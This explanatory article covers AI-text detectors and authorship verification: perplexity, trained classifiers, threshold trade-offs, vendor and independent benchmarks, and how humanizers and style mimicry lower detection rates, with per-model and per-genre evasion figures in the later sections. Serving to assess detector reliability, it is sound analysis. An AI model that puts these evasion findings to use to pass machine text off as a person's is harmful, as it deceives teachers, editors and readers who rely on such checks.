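# Detecting AI-generated text under mimicry and obfuscation: why commercial detectors struggle and what authorship verification adds

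## Two questions about a text: did a machine write it, and did this person write it?

AI-text detection means trying to tell, from the words of a passage alone, whether a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) wrote it. Authorship verification means trying to tell whether a particular person wrote a passage, by comparing it with writing known to be theirs. Both are relevant when someone is suspected of passing off a machine's writing as their own, and people can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

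Suppose a student, Ruth, submits an essay on the causes of the First World War. Her teacher needs only the essay to test whether a machine wrote it. The statistician Ambuj Tewari writes in The Scientist that a detector analyses the text and returns a score, usually a probability, and someone then decides what to do about it. Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words, and others on classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. The detector uses no information about Ruth, so the same essay would get the same score if her brother had submitted it.

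To check whether Ruth wrote the essay, the teacher also needs Ruth's earlier writing. Forensic linguists call the earlier writing the known texts and the essay in doubt the questioned text. A verification program compares habits of wording, grammar and punctuation in the two and scores how closely they match. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, formally define the task as taking documents by a person A and a document by an unknown author U, and deciding whether A = U.

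The known texts do have to be Ruth's own work. If a chatbot wrote her earlier essays too, a match shows only that the new essay resembles the chatbot's work. *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem because it uses answers and reports that University of Melbourne students wrote between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One of the report tasks also took place in a supervised classroom, and a teacher who starts collecting known texts now would want similar supervision.

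If verification finds that the essay does not fit Ruth's earlier work, a chatbot may have written it, but so may a friend or a paid writer. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, a 2024 paper on verification, lists theses by suspected ghostwriters among the documents that forensic analysts examine. Ruth may also have written the essay herself, in a style that has changed. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026), which deals with programming coursework, gives innocent reasons for a sharp break in style. The student may have learned a better approach, followed an example more closely than usual, or had help that the rules allow. A mismatch therefore does not establish that someone else wrote the essay, still less that AI did.

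The opposite mistake is to conclude from a detector's "human" verdict that Ruth wrote the essay. If her brother wrote it for her, the verdict is still correct.

"AI-written" has no settled meaning when a person and a model both contribute to a text. Ruth might draft the essay in Portuguese and have a model translate it, or write it in English and have a model tidy the grammar. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no consistent definition of what they are trying to detect, and that most detectors target the output of common, direct prompts, which is only part of what models can produce. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) similarly notes that people learning English may use AI to translate or polish their writing while the ideas remain their own. Neither a detector nor a verification program measures who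 came up with the ideas in a text.

### Error rates, threshold and AUC

Both kinds of program give a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the verdict changes. The table uses invented counts to show the resulting errors.

| Program | Texts in the test | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 200 essays by people | 10 flagged as AI | False-positive rate: 5% |
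| Detector | 100 essays by a model | 10 passed as human | False-negative rate: 10% |
| Verification | 200 essays by the named student | 16 rejected | False rejection rate: 8% |
| Verification | 100 essays by someone or something else | 15 accepted | False acceptance rate: 15% |

Each rate has its own denominator. The false-positive rate is the share of *human* texts that the detector flags, and adding a thousand AI essays to the test would leave it where it was. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write these definitions as conditional probabilities. With s for the score and τ for the threshold, a detector flags a text when s ≥ τ, so that

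- false-positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)
- false-negative rate = Pr(s < τ, given that a model wrote the text)

Raising τ makes the detector flag fewer texts. In the invented test, a higher threshold might cut the wrongly flagged essays from 10 to 2 (a false-positive rate of 1%) but raise the missed AI essays from 10 to 30 (a false-negative rate of 30%). The size of the trade-off varies, but for a given detector and set of texts, moving the threshold can never lower both rates. Jabarian and Imas say that a school more worried about false accusations than missed cheating should set τ high. A user with the opposite worry should set it low. A vendor who quotes only one of these rates therefore tells the buyer very little.

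AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a program ranks texts, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The 100 AI essays and 200 human essays make 20,000 possible pairs. If the AI essay scores higher in 19,400 of them, the AUC is 0.97. Guessing would give an AUC near 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A program with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold.

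All of these figures depend on knowing who wrote the test texts, which has become difficult for recent writing. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from before 2020 for this reason. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also covers academic writing from 2023 to 2025, where two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of the originals. The paper reports these percentages as flag rates rather than false-positive rates because some of the writers may have used AI without saying so. The true false-positive rate on those texts could be almost as high as the flag rate, or close to zero.

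A "positive" result means AI-written in detection but "same author" in verification. If a detector wrongly flags Ruth's own essay, that is a false positive, but if a verification program wrongly rejects the same essay, that is a false negative. Because the error that harms an innocent student has opposite names in the two fields, "false rejection" and "false acceptance" are safer terms for verification.

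Oliveira and colleagues count machine-written answers as negative cases. They report a "true negative rate" of 60.7% for short answers that GPT-4 wrote to questions their students had also answered, which means that their method rejected 60.7% of the machine's answers. It accepted the other 39.3% as the student's own, which is its false acceptance rate. Zeng and Nini also count AI imitations as negative cases, so a score above zero in their results means that the imitation succeeded.

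### Mimicry, obfuscation and attribution

Writers can try to defeat either kind of program in two broad ways. One is mimicry, which means producing text that resembles a particular person's writing. Zeng and Nini, who call it impersonation, recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed how often she used semicolons, and he put them into his forgeries. The linguists on the case could still see a difference, because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

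Obfuscation means changing a text so that its real source is harder to identify, without imitating a particular person's style. An employee who removes her favourite phrases from an anonymous complaint is obfuscating. So is a student who runs a chatbot's draft through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written.

Ruth could use either obfuscation or mimicry. If she has a model write the essay and a humanizer reword it, the result may get past a detector, but there is no reason to expect it to sound like her. If she pastes in three of her old essays and asks for a new one in the same style, that is mimicry. Forensic linguists seldom see this kind, in which the person being imitated requests the imitation and can supply as many writing samples as the model can accept.

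Authorship attribution, a task closely related to verification, chooses the author of a text from a fixed list of candidates. If the teacher suspects that one of Ruth's 29 classmates wrote the essay, attribution can rank them. But a program that must pick from the list will name a classmate even if a cousin at another school wrote the essay. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, call this the closed version of the problem; in the open version, the true author may be missing from the list. They also use "attribution" more broadly, for the whole field, including AI detection. Verification needs no list of suspects, and *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* recommends it when no other submission in the class looks like the source, or when the worry is a sudden change from the student's earlier work.

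### Where the two fields came from

Verification grew out of stylometry, the measurement of writing style. The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski set out the basics of stylometry in 1890, in a study that tried to put Plato's dialogues in chronological order. Its best-known success came in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace settled who wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. This was an attribution problem, in which they had to choose from a short list of possible authors.

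Some attempts to identify authors by their style have failed badly. In 1901 a researcher tried to distinguish the playwrights John Fletcher and Philip Massinger by Fletcher's fondness for "'em" in place of "them", but went wrong because an editor had expanded every "'em" in the edition of Massinger that he used. In the 1960s A. Q. Morton's computer analysis attributed the letters of St Paul to six authors. When the same method was tested on James Joyce, it attributed *Ulysses* to five people, none of whom had worked on his first novel. This kind of error is now called a false rejection. Forensic linguists brought such comparisons into criminal investigations and the courts, where the questioned text might be a suicide note or messages from a missing person's phone.

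AI-text detectors are much younger. Geng and Poibeau trace them to 2019, when researchers built GLTR to spot text from models such as GPT-2, and Grover to spot AI-written fake news. GPT-2 was an early language model from OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. When OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019, it also published a detector that caught about 95% of that model's output. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to be used alone, and wanted people to combine it with human judgment and information from outside the text.

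OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and, on 31 January 2023, a classifier meant to detect text from many models. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of the AI texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, even though OpenAI had set the threshold to keep false positives low. It therefore flagged AI text only about three times as often as human text. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

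By then, universities were already using detectors on a large scale. Turnitin had checked 65 million essays with its own detector in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

### Who relies on detectors in 2026

Teachers still ask whether a machine wrote a text, and they can now check a whole course cheaply. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a university teacher describes running Pangram on a sample of 578 reading responses from seven years of one class for around $30.

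The larger change is outside education. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack now lets readers scan posts with Pangram, and that Pangram also works with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and PubShield, which screens manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism. Researchers at the University of Maryland used Pangram on 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9% of them. Individuals use it too. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) says people credit the tool with helping to sink a lucrative book deal.

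Large numbers of submissions give editors a reason to use detectors. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received roughly 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions for a time. A magazine has no known texts to compare with a stranger's story, so it can use detection but not authorship verification. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Clarke said that he does not run detectors on submissions, but that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, has compared the atmosphere around detectors to witch hunts.

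NPR also spoke to Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who sent a writing sample to a prospective client and was told that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client told NPR that the scan wasn't the deciding factor and that she chose someone else for experience and fit. McGraw's job as a ghostwriter is to sound like other people, which makes her a less than ideal subject for authorship verification despite her more than twenty years as a professional nonfiction writer.

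## How commercial detectors score a text, and how accurate they are on ordinary text

Some AI-text detectors score a passage by its perplexity, and others use a trained classifier. Pangram and GPTZero both use neural network classifiers today, although many descriptions of GPTZero are out of date on this point.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Anyone can run a model over a finished text and see how much probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of L tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it,

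- log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L
- perplexity = e raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose Ruth's essay contains the sentence "The war began in 1914", and a model gives its five words the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. (These numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.) Their product is 0.0002, so the log-perplexity is −log(0.0002)/5, or 1.70, and the perplexity is about 5.5. This is about what it would be if each word were one of five or six equally likely options. If the last word were instead "pyjamas", with a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity would be about 46.

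Language models favour likely words, so their writing tends to have lower perplexity than people's. Its perplexity also tends to vary less from sentence to sentence. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) defines "burstiness" as the standard deviation of the perplexities of a passage's sentences. Four sentences with perplexities of 20, 21, 21 and 22 have a burstiness of 0.7, while four with perplexities of 10, 18, 27 and 45 have a burstiness of 13. The second set looks more like human writing, because a person may follow a plain sentence with an odd one.

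Both measures can mislead. Some human texts appear so often in a model's training data that the model can predict nearly every word. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example of a text that perplexity-based detectors get wrong. AI text can also have high perplexity when it is scored without its prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable from that prompt, but without it the passage had a higher perplexity than the average for either human or machine text.

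Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second measurement. It runs two closely related models over the passage, and at each position both produce a full list of probabilities for the next token. The program works out how surprising one model's predictions are to the other and averages the result over the passage. This "cross-perplexity" estimates how surprising a machine's own choice of words would be in the same place. The score is a ratio:

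- Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

A passage with a log-perplexity of 2.4 scores 0.8 if its log-cross-perplexity is 3.0, which suggests a machine wrote it, and 1.2 if its log-cross-perplexity is 2.0, which suggests a person did. Hans and colleagues count any score below 0.901 as AI. The ratio correctly flagged the capybara passage, which scored 0.73, but it also flagged some memorised texts written by people. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts they tried scored below the threshold.

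In 2024 Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's output while flagging only 0.01% of human texts. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on its own detector, reports much worse results for Binoculars on text from newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. With false positives held to 1%, it caught 41.9% of the AI essays, 22.4% of the creative writing and less than 2% of the scientific abstracts, paper reviews and product reviews. GPTZero has a commercial interest in that result, and its staff ran Binoculars with two Llama 2 models instead of the original Falcon pair, which may have lowered its scores. But their explanation is plausible: the method needs freely available models that resemble the one that wrote the text, and those they used were by then several years old.

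### Training a classifier

Developers can train a classifier without a theory about predictability. They collect texts whose origin they know and label each one human or AI. The classifier, a neural network, scores each text, and training adjusts its internal settings to bring the scores closer to the labels.

Old human texts are easy to label correctly. Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram, started with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier. The AI texts need more care, because a network will use any difference between them and the human texts. Adam and colleagues point out that in one public collection of scientific papers, a human text was all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while an AI text had normal capitals. A network could learn to sort such a collection by capitalization.

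Pangram trains its detector on pairs of human and AI texts, and generates the AI text with what Emi and Spero call a mirror prompt. If the human text is a three-star review of a particular restaurant, they ask a language model for a three-star review of the same restaurant at about the same length. Because the two texts match in topic and length, the network has to learn to distinguish them by other differences. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on detecting AI text that someone has modified, builds its training data in the same way.

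Adding more random examples soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, apparently because most of them were too easy to teach the network anything new. So Emi and Spero went looking for difficult ones, a technique called hard-negative mining:

1. Train the network on a starting set of human texts and their AI mirrors.
2. Run it over the rest of the human documents and collect some that it wrongly flags as AI.
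3. Have a language model write a mirror of each.
4. Add both versions to the training set, correctly labelled, and train again.
5. Repeat until the network stops improving.

If the network flags a stiff, formulaic book review that a person wrote as AI-generated, the next round of training includes that review alongside an AI review of the same book, so the network can't tell them apart by stiffness alone.

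On human documents that Pangram had kept out of training, this procedure cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles, the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These documents mostly came from the same collections as the training texts, so the results are weaker evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of writing. Email was a harder test because Pangram had left all email out of training, but the report gives two different false-positive rates for it, 0.00% in a table and 0.8% in the text.

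A classifier of this kind doesn't show why it gave a text a particular score. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has described it as essentially a black box, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. GPTZero tries to explain its scores by estimating how much each sentence raises or lowers the document's AI probability. A teacher can then see which sentences affected the score, but not what about them looks like AI.

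### What the companies use today

GPTZero began with perplexity and burstiness, as Emi and Spero note. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes it as running a model such as GPT-2 over each sentence and feeding the two measures into a small classifier. ZeroGPT is a separate product, although that paper says GPTZero is sometimes called by that name. In December 2025, *DAMASHA* still described GPTZero as using "simple statistical signals such as perplexity and burstiness".

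In GPTZero's February 2026 paper, Adam and colleagues describe the detector as a deep-learning classifier. They say they chose this approach because such classifiers do better than perplexity-style measures on the kinds of text they were trained on. The training collection holds about 28 million documents, more than half of them news. Users can dispute verdicts, and the company uses clusters of complaints to decide what data to collect next. It keeps the network's exact architecture secret.

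Less is public about the other two large vendors, Originality.ai and Turnitin. Originality.ai returns a verdict and a confidence figure, but neither shows how the detector works. Neither GPTZero's comparison nor the one by Jabarian and Imas includes Turnitin, so their error rates can't be used to judge how well its detector performs.

GPTZero cuts a text that is too long for its network into separate windows, scores each one and combines the scores. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as possible ways to combine them, and the choice can change the verdict. If nine windows score 0.05 and one scores 0.95, the average is 0.14 and the median 0.05, but the maximum is 0.95. Pangram also scores a text in segments before it produces an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the University of Maryland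 study of 186,000 articles.

Both detectors can also return a "mixed" verdict. Adam and colleagues argue that a score of 50% is ambiguous, because it could mean that the detector is sure that half the text is AI-generated, or only 50% sure that all of it is. GPTZero therefore gives separate probabilities for "human", "AI" and "mixed". Pangram's current interface reports what fraction of a document is human, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated.

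GPTZero's "AI" category includes "polished" text, which a person wrote and a model then tidied up. If Ruth wrote her essay herself and had a chatbot correct the grammar, an overall verdict of "AI" could therefore be correct by GPTZero's definition. The more specific "polished" label would help her if her teacher looked at it. In the company's test of 4,631 polished texts, the detector labelled 90% as polished and 5% as simply AI.

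Another approach is to score how much AI has edited a text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a detector called EditLens, which classifies texts scoring below 0.16 as human, those from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and those above 0.63 as AI-generated.

A detector's measured accuracy depends on whether a "mixed" verdict counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors labeled very few of them "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI raised GPTZero's false-positive rate somewhat and Pangram's much more. It also lowers the miss rate, as the research group Epoch AI found when it tested AI imitations of particular writers. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will therefore get more false positives than the published rates suggest.

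### Accuracy on plainly prompted text

A widely cited 2023 study of 14 detectors found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. The study did not include Pangram, which now advertises 99.98% accuracy. The best independent test of the leading products gives that claim some support, at least for ordinary text.

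Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, collected 1,992 human passages: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set of 1,992. The published prompt gives a topic and a length, and asks for a clear, "human-like" passage. They then tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and RoBERTa-base, an open-source detector that OpenAI built to recognise GPT-2.

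The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 and after Jabarian and Imas adjusted each threshold to keep false positives at or below 0.5%. Each range runs from the model whose text the detector missed least often to the model whose text it missed most often.

| Detector | Human text flagged (threshold 0.5) | AI text missed (threshold 0.5) | AI text missed (false positives capped at 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
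| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

Pangram flagged none of the human passages at the 0.5 threshold, but with a sample of that size, its true rate of flagging human text could still be as high as about 0.15%. The cap allowed it to flag a few human passages, so Jabarian and Imas could lower its threshold, and it missed less AI text than at 0.5.

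GPTZero missed 100% of AI text under the 0.5% false-positive cap because it exceeded that cap by about four human passages. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, probably because about 14 human passages scored at or near the maximum. No usable threshold would avoid flagging enough of them, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With the cap at 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI text, and at the 0.5 threshold it missed less than Pangram for three of the four models. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% column would wrongly conclude that GPTZero is useless.

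Originality.ai ranked texts well, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for every combination of genre and model, but it scored many of Claude's novel excerpts far below 0.5. A user who kept the threshold at 0.5 would have missed 37.3% of Claude Opus 4's text. RoBERTa-base flagged almost everything, so it missed very little AI text until the cap was applied. It was built to detect one early model, and its results show how badly such a detector can do on later ones.

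Length clearly affected accuracy. To compare genres, Jabarian and Imas chose, for each detector and genre, the threshold that gave the largest gap between the share of AI text caught and the share of human text flagged. At these thresholds, Pangram made no errors on résumés or on novel excerpts, which averaged almost 1,000 words. On Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human-written ones, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. Pangram missed 2% of the restaurant reviews written by Gemini, and GPTZero missed 7%.

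These results by genre overstate the accuracy of all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts they then used to measure the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a teacher with one essay has no way to find the best threshold for that kind of text.

On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human texts in any genre as AI-generated, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Both had their highest miss rates on short news items by Claude Opus 4, 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero. All the news miss rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were only nine such items per model, so Pangram's 22% would be two passages. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this test because it did not return scores for some of the passages.

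They also ran all the AI passages through StealthGPT, a humanizer. For any genre and model, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

The mix of texts probably makes the overall error rates lower than they would be in a school. The test includes no student essays, and half its passages are from novels on Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. These passages are long, and telling an old novel from Claude's prose should be easier than telling a student's essay from ChatGPT's.

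### Tests by the companies, and tests on real websites

Each company comes out first in its own comparison. Emi and Spero tested 1,976 documents in 2024 and gave Pangram an accuracy of 99%, while GPTZero missed 10% of the AI text and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9% of the human text. In Adam and colleagues' 2026 tests, the order was different:

| Share of AI text caught | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality.ai |
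|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Paper reviews | 99.7% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Creative writing | 97.4% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| Product reviews | 98.3% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

All three detectors did well on essays, the category most relevant to Ruth. Only GPTZero combined a false-positive rate below 1% with a catch rate above 97% in every category, as the paper stresses, but its advantage over Pangram came entirely from catching more AI text. Each test set was half human and half AI text, so the false-positive rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and catch rates. They are at most about 0.2% for Pangram and 0.4% for GPTZero.

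On reworded and humanized text, the two companies rank in the opposite order from the StealthGPT test. In GPTZero's own test, GPTZero caught 93.5% of this text, Originality.ai 57.3% and Pangram 49.7%. However, Adam and colleagues had trained GPTZero on output from the same nine humanizing services used in the test, including StealthGPT, which makes the comparison less fair to the other detectors.

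The studies also tested different versions. Jabarian and Imas used the detectors available in 2025, and Adam and colleagues tested Pangram 3.1 against GPTZero 4.1b. On its *AI Detection* page, GPTZero complains that even academics treat detectors as if they never changed, and says benchmarks should name the exact version. The complaint is fair, and because detectors change, an error rate can go out of date without the user noticing.

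Detector accuracy is harder to measure on text from real websites, because nobody can be certain who wrote it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined 105 articles from sites with a reputation for publishing low-quality AI text. If AI wrote all of them, Pangram missed 31.4% and GPTZero about 30.4%. The real miss rates could be lower, since humans may have written some of the articles, but they would have to be much lower to match the results on texts that researchers generated themselves.

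The detectors also disagree with each other more than one would expect from their low error rates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 500 articles Pangram had called human and 500 it had called AI. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second, even with "mixed" counted as AI. One can't tell which detector was wrong about the 118 disputed articles without knowing who wrote them.

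### Why a cautious detector misses some AI text

In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted*, the Authors Guild describes a small test of whether detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. It submitted ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, to five detectors. Pangram gave every article an AI score of 0%. Originality.ai's scores never exceeded 1%, and Grammarly's highest was 9%, for an obituary of Joan Didion. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%. Sidekicker gave every article at least 71%, and two of them 100%.

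The test is good evidence against ZeroGPT and Sidekicker, which repeatedly scored human text as substantially AI, but much weaker evidence in favor of the other three. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all such articles would have about a one-in-eighteen chance of clearing all ten. And because the Guild used no AI text, a program that labeled every text human would have scored perfectly. The Decoder makes the same point and adds that the successful detectors seem to be tuned to avoid false positives and may miss plenty of AI text.

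As long as the scores of human and AI texts overlap, detectors have to miss some AI texts to avoid flagging human ones. A customer or a chatbot could have written "Great blender, arrived on time", and no detector can tell which from those five words. If some human texts score 0.8, a company has to set the threshold above 0.8 to avoid flagging them, and every AI text that scores below the threshold will pass as human.

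Adam and colleagues explain that GPTZero deliberately changes doubtful "AI" and "mixed" verdicts to "human", because most users will never set their own threshold and a false accusation can do real harm.

How much AI text this lets through depends on how much the scores of human and AI text overlap. Jabarian and Imas' results for Originality.ai on Claude Opus 4 show a large overlap. The detector missed 0.8% of Claude's passages when it flagged 4.8% of the human ones, 13.7% when it flagged 1%, and 51.3% at the strictest setting, where it flagged just one human passage in the whole collection. Pangram, also flagging a single human passage, missed 1.8%.

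## What happens when a model copies a particular writer's style

When a model copies a real person's style, its text can score in the range of human text, and a detector then misses it.

Without samples to copy, chatbots write in recognisable house styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the stories, news articles and op-eds that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had written. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also described the three styles similarly. GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms. Claude's news articles tend to end with a quotation, and Gemini often gives invented people the same few names. A classifier trained on AI text can learn regularities like these even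 if no one has described them.

Suppose Ruth pastes three of her old essays into a chatbot and asks for a fourth in the same style. The model chooses each word based on all the text it has been given, which now includes her essays. If she writes "kicked off" where a chatbot would write "commenced", "kicked off" becomes more likely. If she tends to follow a long sentence with a very short one, the new essay will probably do so too. The content can also change. If each of her essays is built around a single anecdote, the model may start with an anecdote instead of a balanced survey of causes.

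Most of the AI text used to train detectors was probably written without a sample of a particular writer's work. The mirror prompts that Pangram described in 2024 match a human text's topic and length but don't specify a voice. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram score text from models without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot) as mostly human. They also found that giving a model human text to continue nudges its scores in the same direction. Both detectors therefore seem to depend heavily on the chatbot manner, which a writing sample helps to displace.

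### Cues that point the wrong way

Mimicry can weaken a detector's cues and even reverse its rankings. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open detectors that use a language model's word probabilities, and found that some rated human writing as more likely to be AI-generated than the imitations.

The researchers built two sets of imitations. For the first, they fine-tuned three small models on the books of seven classic authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain, and had the models continue passages from their opening words. For the second, they showed four larger models one to three posts by an ordinary blogger and had them continue another post. The seven detectors averaged an AUC of 0.87 on a general collection of ChatGPT text. On the blog imitations, the average ranged from 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.40 for GPT-4o, and on the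 classic authors it ranged from 0.49 to 0.32.

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. The AUC of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 0.99 on ChatGPT text to 0.09 on one model's imitations of the classics. This means that in about 91% of pairs, the detector gave the real passage a more machine-like score than the imitation.

Gao and colleagues call this the feature-inversion trap. They trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary human news writing from Austen's prose, then ran it on AI versions of both. It scored the AI news as more ordinary than the human news, but the AI Austen as more Austen-like than the real Austen. A detector that treats ordinariness as a sign of AI will therefore do well on the news but rate Austen's own prose as more likely to be AI-generated than the imitation.

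Two features of the classic-author test probably exaggerate the effect. The models that imitated the classics were base versions, without instruction tuning, so their text might have looked human even if they had copied nobody. Austen's novels are also widely available online, so the models inside the detectors have probably memorised parts of them, which makes her real sentences look predictable and therefore machine-made. Binoculars misclassified the US Constitution for the same reason. This second objection applies less to the blog results, which vary greatly with the imitating model. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.99 on Qwen2.5-72B's blog posts but only 0.58 on GPT-4o's.

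### Epoch AI's test of three commercial detectors

In July 2026 Epoch AI tested commercial detectors, which Gao and colleagues did not do, using 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022. The passages came from 99 well-known writers, five from each, and the writers were divided equally among bloggers, authors of short fiction and scientists.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote a new one in the same style, on a topic it chose. Epoch reduced that topic to a prompt of a few words, and the same model wrote the second passage from the prompt alone. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages on matching topics, so a difference in topic can't explain a difference in miss rates.

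The table gives the results for Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's May 2026 model and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2, all at their default settings.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Blog imitations missed | Fiction imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
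| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly everything that the models wrote from a short prompt. When the same models were given five samples of an author's writing, each detector missed between 30 and 53 of their 297 passages. Scientific writing accounted for most of the increase in misses for Pangram and GPTZero. Of Pangram's 30 misses, 25 were scientific passages and only one was fiction.

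Which model evaded detection best depended on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but only 5% each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's, while Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5's, missing 27%.

Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific passages (16 of 33), the highest miss rate for any combination of detector, genre and model. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. This was also the highest of 27 rates, and the highest rate among many small samples tends to fall when the test is repeated. The miss rates of 24% to 29% for scientific writing as a whole are based on 99 passages per detector and are a better guide.

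Epoch counted a passage as caught only if the detector's verdict was "AI". Some of the missed passages were rated "mixed", and a teacher who saw that verdict would be unlikely to conclude that Ruth had written the whole essay herself. If "mixed" counts as a catch, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai has no "mixed" verdict. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero rated any of the 495 human passages "mixed", so in this test, unlike on the older admissions essays, counting "mixed" would have caught more AI text without adding false positives.

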